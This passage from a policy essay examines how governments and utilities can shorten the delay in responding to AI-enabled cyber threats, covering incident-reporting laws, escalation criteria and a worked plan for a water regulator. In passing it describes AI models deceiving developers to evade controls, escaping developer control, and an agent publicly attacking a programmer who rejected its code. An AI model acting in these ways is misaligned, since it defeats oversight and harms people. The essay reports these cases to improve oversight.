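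The essay also argues that AI developers learn less from an accident than NASA's engineers did from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. The engineers could trace the likely causes and rebuild the spacecraft because they understood every part of it, whereas AI developers do not understand their models that well. This is a serious objection to relying on warnings to control AI agents, and OpenAI's second incident in September is some evidence for it. The objection applies much less to hardening. The staff at Braham, for example, did not have to understand any AI model to know which connection to cut.

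### Is a disaster needed at all?

Others who worry about AI disagree that governments will act only after people die. They point out that concern has risen quickly since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe, and that smaller events such as the Hugging Face breach draw attention to the danger. They also argue that AI differs from most hazards because it threatens politicians personally. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

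The nuclear example is weaker evidence than it seems. Recognition came early, but governments used it to build the bomb first, and later disarmament talks broke down over the details. The response to Mythos Preview is better evidence, because banks and regulators acted on a demonstration and spent money on defence. Water utilities received official warnings in April, but most could do little with them. A demonstration seems to be enough for an institution that has the staff and money to respond.

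One objection is that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional, so arguments will not change them until something frightening happens. A vivid scenario or film might have a similar effect to a real event. This is risky, because people who want action have a reason to exaggerate weak evidence. Some researchers therefore suggest that governments and companies decide in advance how they would respond to particular kinds of incident, before anyone is under pressure to excuse or exaggerate one.

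### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration holds that AI needs few new rules. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out compulsory licences for new models. There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law against misuse. Breaking into a water plant is a crime whether or not the intruder used AI, and TSA and CISA issued the quickest protective orders of recent years under powers they already had. A new AI law might take years and still leave the controllers connected to the internet.

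The case that existing rules are enough is good for federal agencies, and for pipelines since 2021. It is poor for water systems, where EPA tried to use its existing powers and gave up under legal challenge. Criminal law also does little to deter hackers who work for hostile governments. Water systems lack a general, funded security rule, which would not need to mention AI.

### Do warnings slow the race?

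The remaining objection is that warnings do not change the incentives of companies and countries competing to build the most capable AI. An attack by a foreign enemy may even strengthen those incentives. Suspicion over the water attacks fell on Iran, and a public that blames a foreign enemy is more likely to want better AI at home than less of it. Critics of the proposed pause say that slowing American development would make the country less competitive.

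Events in September 2026 give the objection some support. Dario Amodei, who had earlier said that much stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed. But the only step Anthropic took on its own was to admit the evaluators, which a company can do without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI promised to do the same.

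This problem affects hardening less, because a country can repair its water systems while racing to build better models. But the race can shorten the buffer, the time defenders have before open-weight models match closed ones. If competition cuts that time from seven months to four, every water utility has three fewer months to find its controllers and take them off the internet.

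## What can shorten the delay?

A month saved on recognition, decision or implementation shortens the total delay by the same amount. The measures that save time differ in cost and in how easy they are to abandon. Most are too recent to have a long track record. The evidence is strongest for measures that use an agency's existing powers.

### Tests that reach somebody who can act

A laboratory test shortens the recognition lag only if its result reaches a body that can order hardening. This route is short in Britain, where AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are both part of government. The centre published its advice alongside AISI's December result.

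In the United States, notifying the government depends more on the developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements in several countries. Anthropic had committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need security above its ASL-2 level, and Google DeepMind had committed to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability level. Neither phrase names an agency, and the agency notified may have no power over banks or water systems.

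California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the larger developers of the most advanced models to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are normally due every three months, which is most of a four-month buffer. New York also requires a public summary of a new model's risks before or at its release. A developer can comply by publishing on release day, which gives defenders no advance notice.

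Developers' own tests provide the least information about the open-weight models that end the buffer. Both open-weight models that AISI compared with closed ones in July were Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Government testers can examine an open-weight model once it is released, but by then attackers have it too.

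### Early access for defenders

A defender with early access to a model can use it to look for flaws in its own systems, as JPMorgan did with Mythos Preview. Toner also suggests paying for new defensive tools, so that a model's hacking skills are built into widely used security software before attackers get them. That would suit a small water utility, which could install an update but could not run a model against its own network.

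The evidence for early access comes mostly from Project Glasswing, whose members were rich and well staffed. Each additional organisation with access is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse the model. Defenders with access also find flaws faster than they repair them, so early access can move the delay from recognition to implementation without shortening the total by much.

### Incident reports in California and New York

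California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act copies some of SB 53's key definitions but sets a much shorter reporting deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table is based on the copy of California's reporting section in the legal database Counsel Stack and on the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

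| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
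| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| What the report contains | Date, reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

New York counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies are publicly known to have reached that scale. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), by the legal research institute LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to fall under the California law in January 2026. Fines in California can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

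The deadlines matter less than the definition of what developers must report. The text of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
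- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four require harm. Theft of a model's weights would probably shorten the buffer most, since it could give attackers a closed model immediately, but the theft alone does not count.

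The breach of Hugging Face showed the same gap in California's law. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Lawyers were less certain, and LawAI called it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has a similar act. The public learned the details because OpenAI and outside investigators published them. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's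 security and expose that company's confidential information.

Even a prompt report may not reach anyone who can harden a likely target. Both offices can pass reports to other agencies but don't have to, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The yearly summaries are anonymised, and a report filed in January 2026 would first appear in the one due in January 2027, well after a buffer of four to seven months had ended. There is good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of an attack helps imitators, but the offices could send a short technical warning to the agencies responsible for the targets within days of receiving a report, without naming the developer.

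The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting incidents based on their severity. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

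### When should one country alert the others?

Attackers can use the same model in any country, so a government that learns of an incident may need to warn others. In April 2026, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed criteria for deciding when. They started with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws and from fields such as disease control, nuclear safety and finance, and kept eight. An official works through them in order:

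1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is it in scope? Military uses, for example, may not be.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm?
6. Is the harm spreading across borders?
7. Is any of it irreversible, with effects in other countries?
8. If nothing serious happened, was it a near miss that could recur elsewhere?

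An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means an international response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action. A near miss can be classed as an "alert" at most.

Escalation is immediate, even without any harm, when a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when somebody has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or when a system has escaped its developer's control. Gomez and colleagues chose these cases because the time to intervene is short and the developer who sees the danger usually cannot see the harm that follows. Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach three months later would probably have led to escalation, although California's office found nothing to report.

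The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks leave out intent, because an outbreak may need the same response whether or not somebody caused it. Leaving out the attacker's intent also suits hardening, since a defender can then act before anyone has settled who was responsible.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

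| Incident | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign using Claude Code | Escalate | Little, since the developer could trace the AI's part |
| Sexualised fake images made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Each image alone scored below the severity threshold |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | No starting date, and no severity scale that fits |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | No sign of it in any developer's systems |
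| Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate | The same |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm happened, but much was possible |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Nobody knew who ran the agent or which model it used |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Nobody knew whether AI had helped |
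| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Out of scope, despite the highest estimated severity |
| Warning signs in a user's chats before a Canadian school shooting | Discard | The AI service could have raised the alarm but did not cause the attack |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious incidents with a traceable cause, and poorly for harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 of its users each week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but neither this nor the fake images reached "severe" in any single category. Gomez and colleagues called the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for such harms. Both incidents escalated because they crossed borders, but any harm from a product sold worldwide does that, so this criterion would trigger alerts constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest alerting on a rise above a normal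 level instead, as banks do with fraud, but nobody has agreed on what level is normal.

The explanation for escalating the fake images is inconsistent. One passage attributes the escalation to the combined severity of all the images, and another to their spread across borders. If the document that sets out the criteria gives two reasons for one result, officials in different countries could easily reach different results.

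The ricin plot matters most for hardening. The criteria excluded it because AI's role was unknown, but it would have been escalated at once if a model was confirmed to have given expert-level help. Confirming this could take months. An official concerned with defence would want to hear about the plot anyway, yet the criteria have no intermediate result for a grave threat whose cause is uncertain.

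The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, so the trial had no independent answer key. The team also worked from published accounts and had time to think. Having officials from several countries sort unfamiliar incidents in an afternoon would be more informative, and the team recommends such exercises. It concludes that better triggers will achieve little until governments agree on definitions and can get the developers' data. No binding AI law yet requires reports of near misses, so officials may not learn of some warnings that come without harm.

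### Promises with a threshold

Some delay arises because officials or managers start arguing about what to do only after the evidence arrives. They can have that argument earlier and write down the result as a rule, such as "if a model can do X, then protection Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on AI risk, called such rules "if-then commitments". People who disagree about how soon a danger will come can still agree on how to respond if it does.

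AI developers have put such rules into their safety policies, which twelve companies had published by December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty had not published the policy they promised.

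A threshold has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. The rule was useful because doubt led to protection instead of further study.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that stops alone takes all the losses while its rivals carry on. This was equally true in September 2023, when Anthropic published the policy containing the commitment. The policy director of METR, a research organisation that had helped to develop the policy, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually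 and no single step seems alarming enough to stop.

The case shows that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, which is when others rely on it most. Laws now make this harder to do quietly. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, with a justification, and lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But each developer still sets its own thresholds. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require the state office to set minimum standards by July 2028.

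Vague wording also weakens a threshold. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and called its own policy's wording ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026). Gomez and colleagues found a similar fault in the EU's AI Act, which counts infringements of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents without giving a measurable sign of one. A threshold that requires action has to be something a tester can check during testing, such as the number of successful intrusions in ten attempts.

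These policies bind the company that builds the model. An if-then rule for defenders has to bind the agency or utility at risk, as CISA's repair deadlines already do. The government can withdraw such a rule too, as OMB did with its software attestation requirement, but only openly and through a formal document.

### Orders written in advance

Agencies that already had a suitable legal power responded fastest to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, but having the power is not enough, since TSA had left its power unused for years. An agency also needs a draft order, an estimate of its cost, and the industry's comments on the draft before the order is needed.

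China has gone furthest in planning explicitly for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what to do before, during and after an incident. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This is some evidence that prepared institutions act quickly, but it does not show that the plan caused the quick response. Telling offices to stop using a program is also far easier than rebuilding a water plant's controls.

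An order written in advance may fit the previous attack better than the next one. It may also work badly for operators, as TSA's second pipeline directive did. Consulting operators in a quiet period would catch many of these faults. Agencies can find others by rehearsing, and Zhang and colleagues recommend regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. A draft order should state the required result, such as that strangers cannot reach any pump controller from the internet, and let operators choose the method, because methods go out of date sooner.

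### Protection that is useful in any case

Institutions can start immediately on measures that would be worth having even if the new threat proved false. Bernardi and colleagues sort society's defences against AI misuse into three kinds. Some make the harmful use harder or more expensive, such as better intruder detection. Others stop the use from succeeding, for example by limiting sensitive files to a few employees who need a colleague's approval to open them. The rest limit the damage afterwards, such as plans for rapid repair and spare capacity in power and water systems, which helps after storms as well as attacks.

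Toner's examples for biology have the same advantage. Stocks of protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and a flu vaccine that works against every strain would all help in a natural pandemic. She also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is aimed more narrowly at people who misuse it.

The effect on the decision to wait can be large. In the earlier example, with a cost of $10 million and a possible loss of $40 million, the threshold for acting now was 20%. If the same measure would save $8 million in ordinary attacks and accidents over its life, its net cost is only $2 million, and the threshold falls to

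2 / (2 + 40) = 4.8%

If the ordinary savings reach $10 million, the measure pays for itself and the forecast no longer matters.

Braham's backup, for example, was useful no matter who the intruders were, but good backups would not have kept Russian spies out of the networks that installed the tampered SolarWinds update. Publishing another list of basic measures also saves no time unless somebody supplies the staff or money to carry them out.

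### Two ways to gain time

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer itself. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and testers can forecast it sooner.

Developers already slow the spread of new capabilities somewhat by keeping their newest models closed, since open equivalents arrive months later. Toner favours keeping this delay but opposes trying to prevent the spread permanently, because enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Bernardi and colleagues describe milder measures, such as releasing a model to gradually larger groups of users or offering it only through a service the developer can monitor.

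Slower release disadvantages people who mean no harm, because researchers can examine an open model more closely and small companies can build on it without depending on a rival. Slower release is also fragile, since one capable developer can end the release delay for everybody by publishing its weights.

Forecasting a capability earlier lets hardening start sooner without delaying users. Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, can inform these forecasts. The EU's Code has developers define at least one risk tier that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might reach it, so that authorities can prepare. Forecasts can be wrong, as AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was.

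Each month of delayed release or advance forecasting adds a month to defenders' buffer. If open-weight models are four months behind, a three-month delay in release and a forecast made three months ahead would together give defenders ten months. But a forecast adds no time if nobody believes it, whereas a delayed release helps even an institution that hasn't noticed the threat.

### The cost of false alarms

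Every measure that speeds up recognition will also produce more false alarms. Suppose a regulator receives ten alarms over several years, only one of them real. A full response costs $200 million, and ignoring the real threat would lose $1.5 billion. Responding fully to all ten would cost $2 billion, more than the loss it prevents. Suppose instead that the regulator spends $10 million on a first step for each alarm, then asks for an independent check, which confirms the real alarm and clears eight of the nine false ones. The first steps cost $100 million, and full responses to the real alarm and the remaining false one cost $400 million, for a total of $500 million.

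The saving depends on the check being quick and fairly reliable. If the check takes six months, the regulator may confirm the real threat just as the buffer ends.

Acting on a false alarm costs money, but it also does harm that is harder to measure. Operators who have disconnected equipment for nothing will be slower to do it again, and evidence from tornado warnings suggests that years of false alarms can lead to more deaths. Repairs can also do damage, as the NSA found when its classified network went offline. A regulator can protect its credibility somewhat by explaining each cancelled alarm, especially whether the warning was mistaken or the danger was real and passed by luck. It can also order cheap, reversible steps first, so that operators lose little if the alarm is mistaken.

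### A plan for a water regulator

Suppose a government testing institute finds that a new closed model can break into a common type of pump controller and change its settings without expert help. Nobody has yet used the model this way. The plan below assumes that a water regulator can legally issue temporary orders. TSA has this kind of power over pipelines, but the EPA would probably need Congress to grant it, given what happened to its 2023 policy.

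The institute sends its results to named duty officers at the water regulator, the national cybersecurity agency and the controller's manufacturer. It reports how many attempts succeeded, what human help the model had, and which protections were switched off. The regulator's officer must either issue the first order or publish reasons for not issuing it.

Two thresholds, published beforehand, determine which order the regulator issues. If the institute's test achieves one successful intrusion on equipment that at least 500 utilities use, the regulator issues an inventory order, which gives utilities two weeks to list every controller of that type that can be reached from the internet. If a second laboratory repeats the intrusion in at least five of ten attempts, on controllers set up as utilities install them, the regulator issues the disconnection order. Neither threshold requires a real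 attack or proof that AI caused one, but if a utility reports a real intrusion by the same method, the regulator skips the second test.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The institute's test succeeds |
| 2 | The three duty officers have the results |
| 7 | The regulator issues the inventory order or explains why not |
| 21 | Utilities return their lists |
| 35 | The second laboratory reports |
| 40 | The regulator issues the disconnection order or cancels the inventory order |
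| 100 | Utilities have complied |

If the closed model goes on sale on day 0, the work ends about three weeks before the earliest end of the four-to-seven-month buffer. Testing the model before its release would widen this small margin.

An example with invented but plausible costs shows why the two orders need different evidence. Suppose the inventory costs $5 million, disconnection costs $60 million, and a year's delay would lose $200 million if the threat is real. The inventory is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is above 2.4% (5/205), and disconnection if it is above 23% (60/260). After the institute's test, officials might put the chance at 10%, enough for the inventory alone. Suppose a second laboratory would repeat the result 80% of the time if the threat is real, and 10% of the time if the first result came from a quirk of the test. A successful repeat raises the chance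 to 47%, and a failure lowers it to 2.4%.

The disconnection order was drafted and opened to comment the year before. It requires utilities to take listed controllers off the internet or put them behind a connection with multifactor authentication. Utilities must also test a backup and practise running the plant by hand. A few volunteers make the change first, in case it stops the pumps. Utilities with only one or two technical staff can call on a government team, and many of them would miss the deadline without that help.

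The inventory order lapses on day 60 unless the regulator has issued the disconnection order. The disconnection order lapses after twelve months unless the regulator publishes new evidence for renewing it. If later tests show that the attack does not work on controllers in normal use, the regulator must withdraw the order within 30 days. Utilities may then reconnect their equipment, and they keep the backups and the lists.
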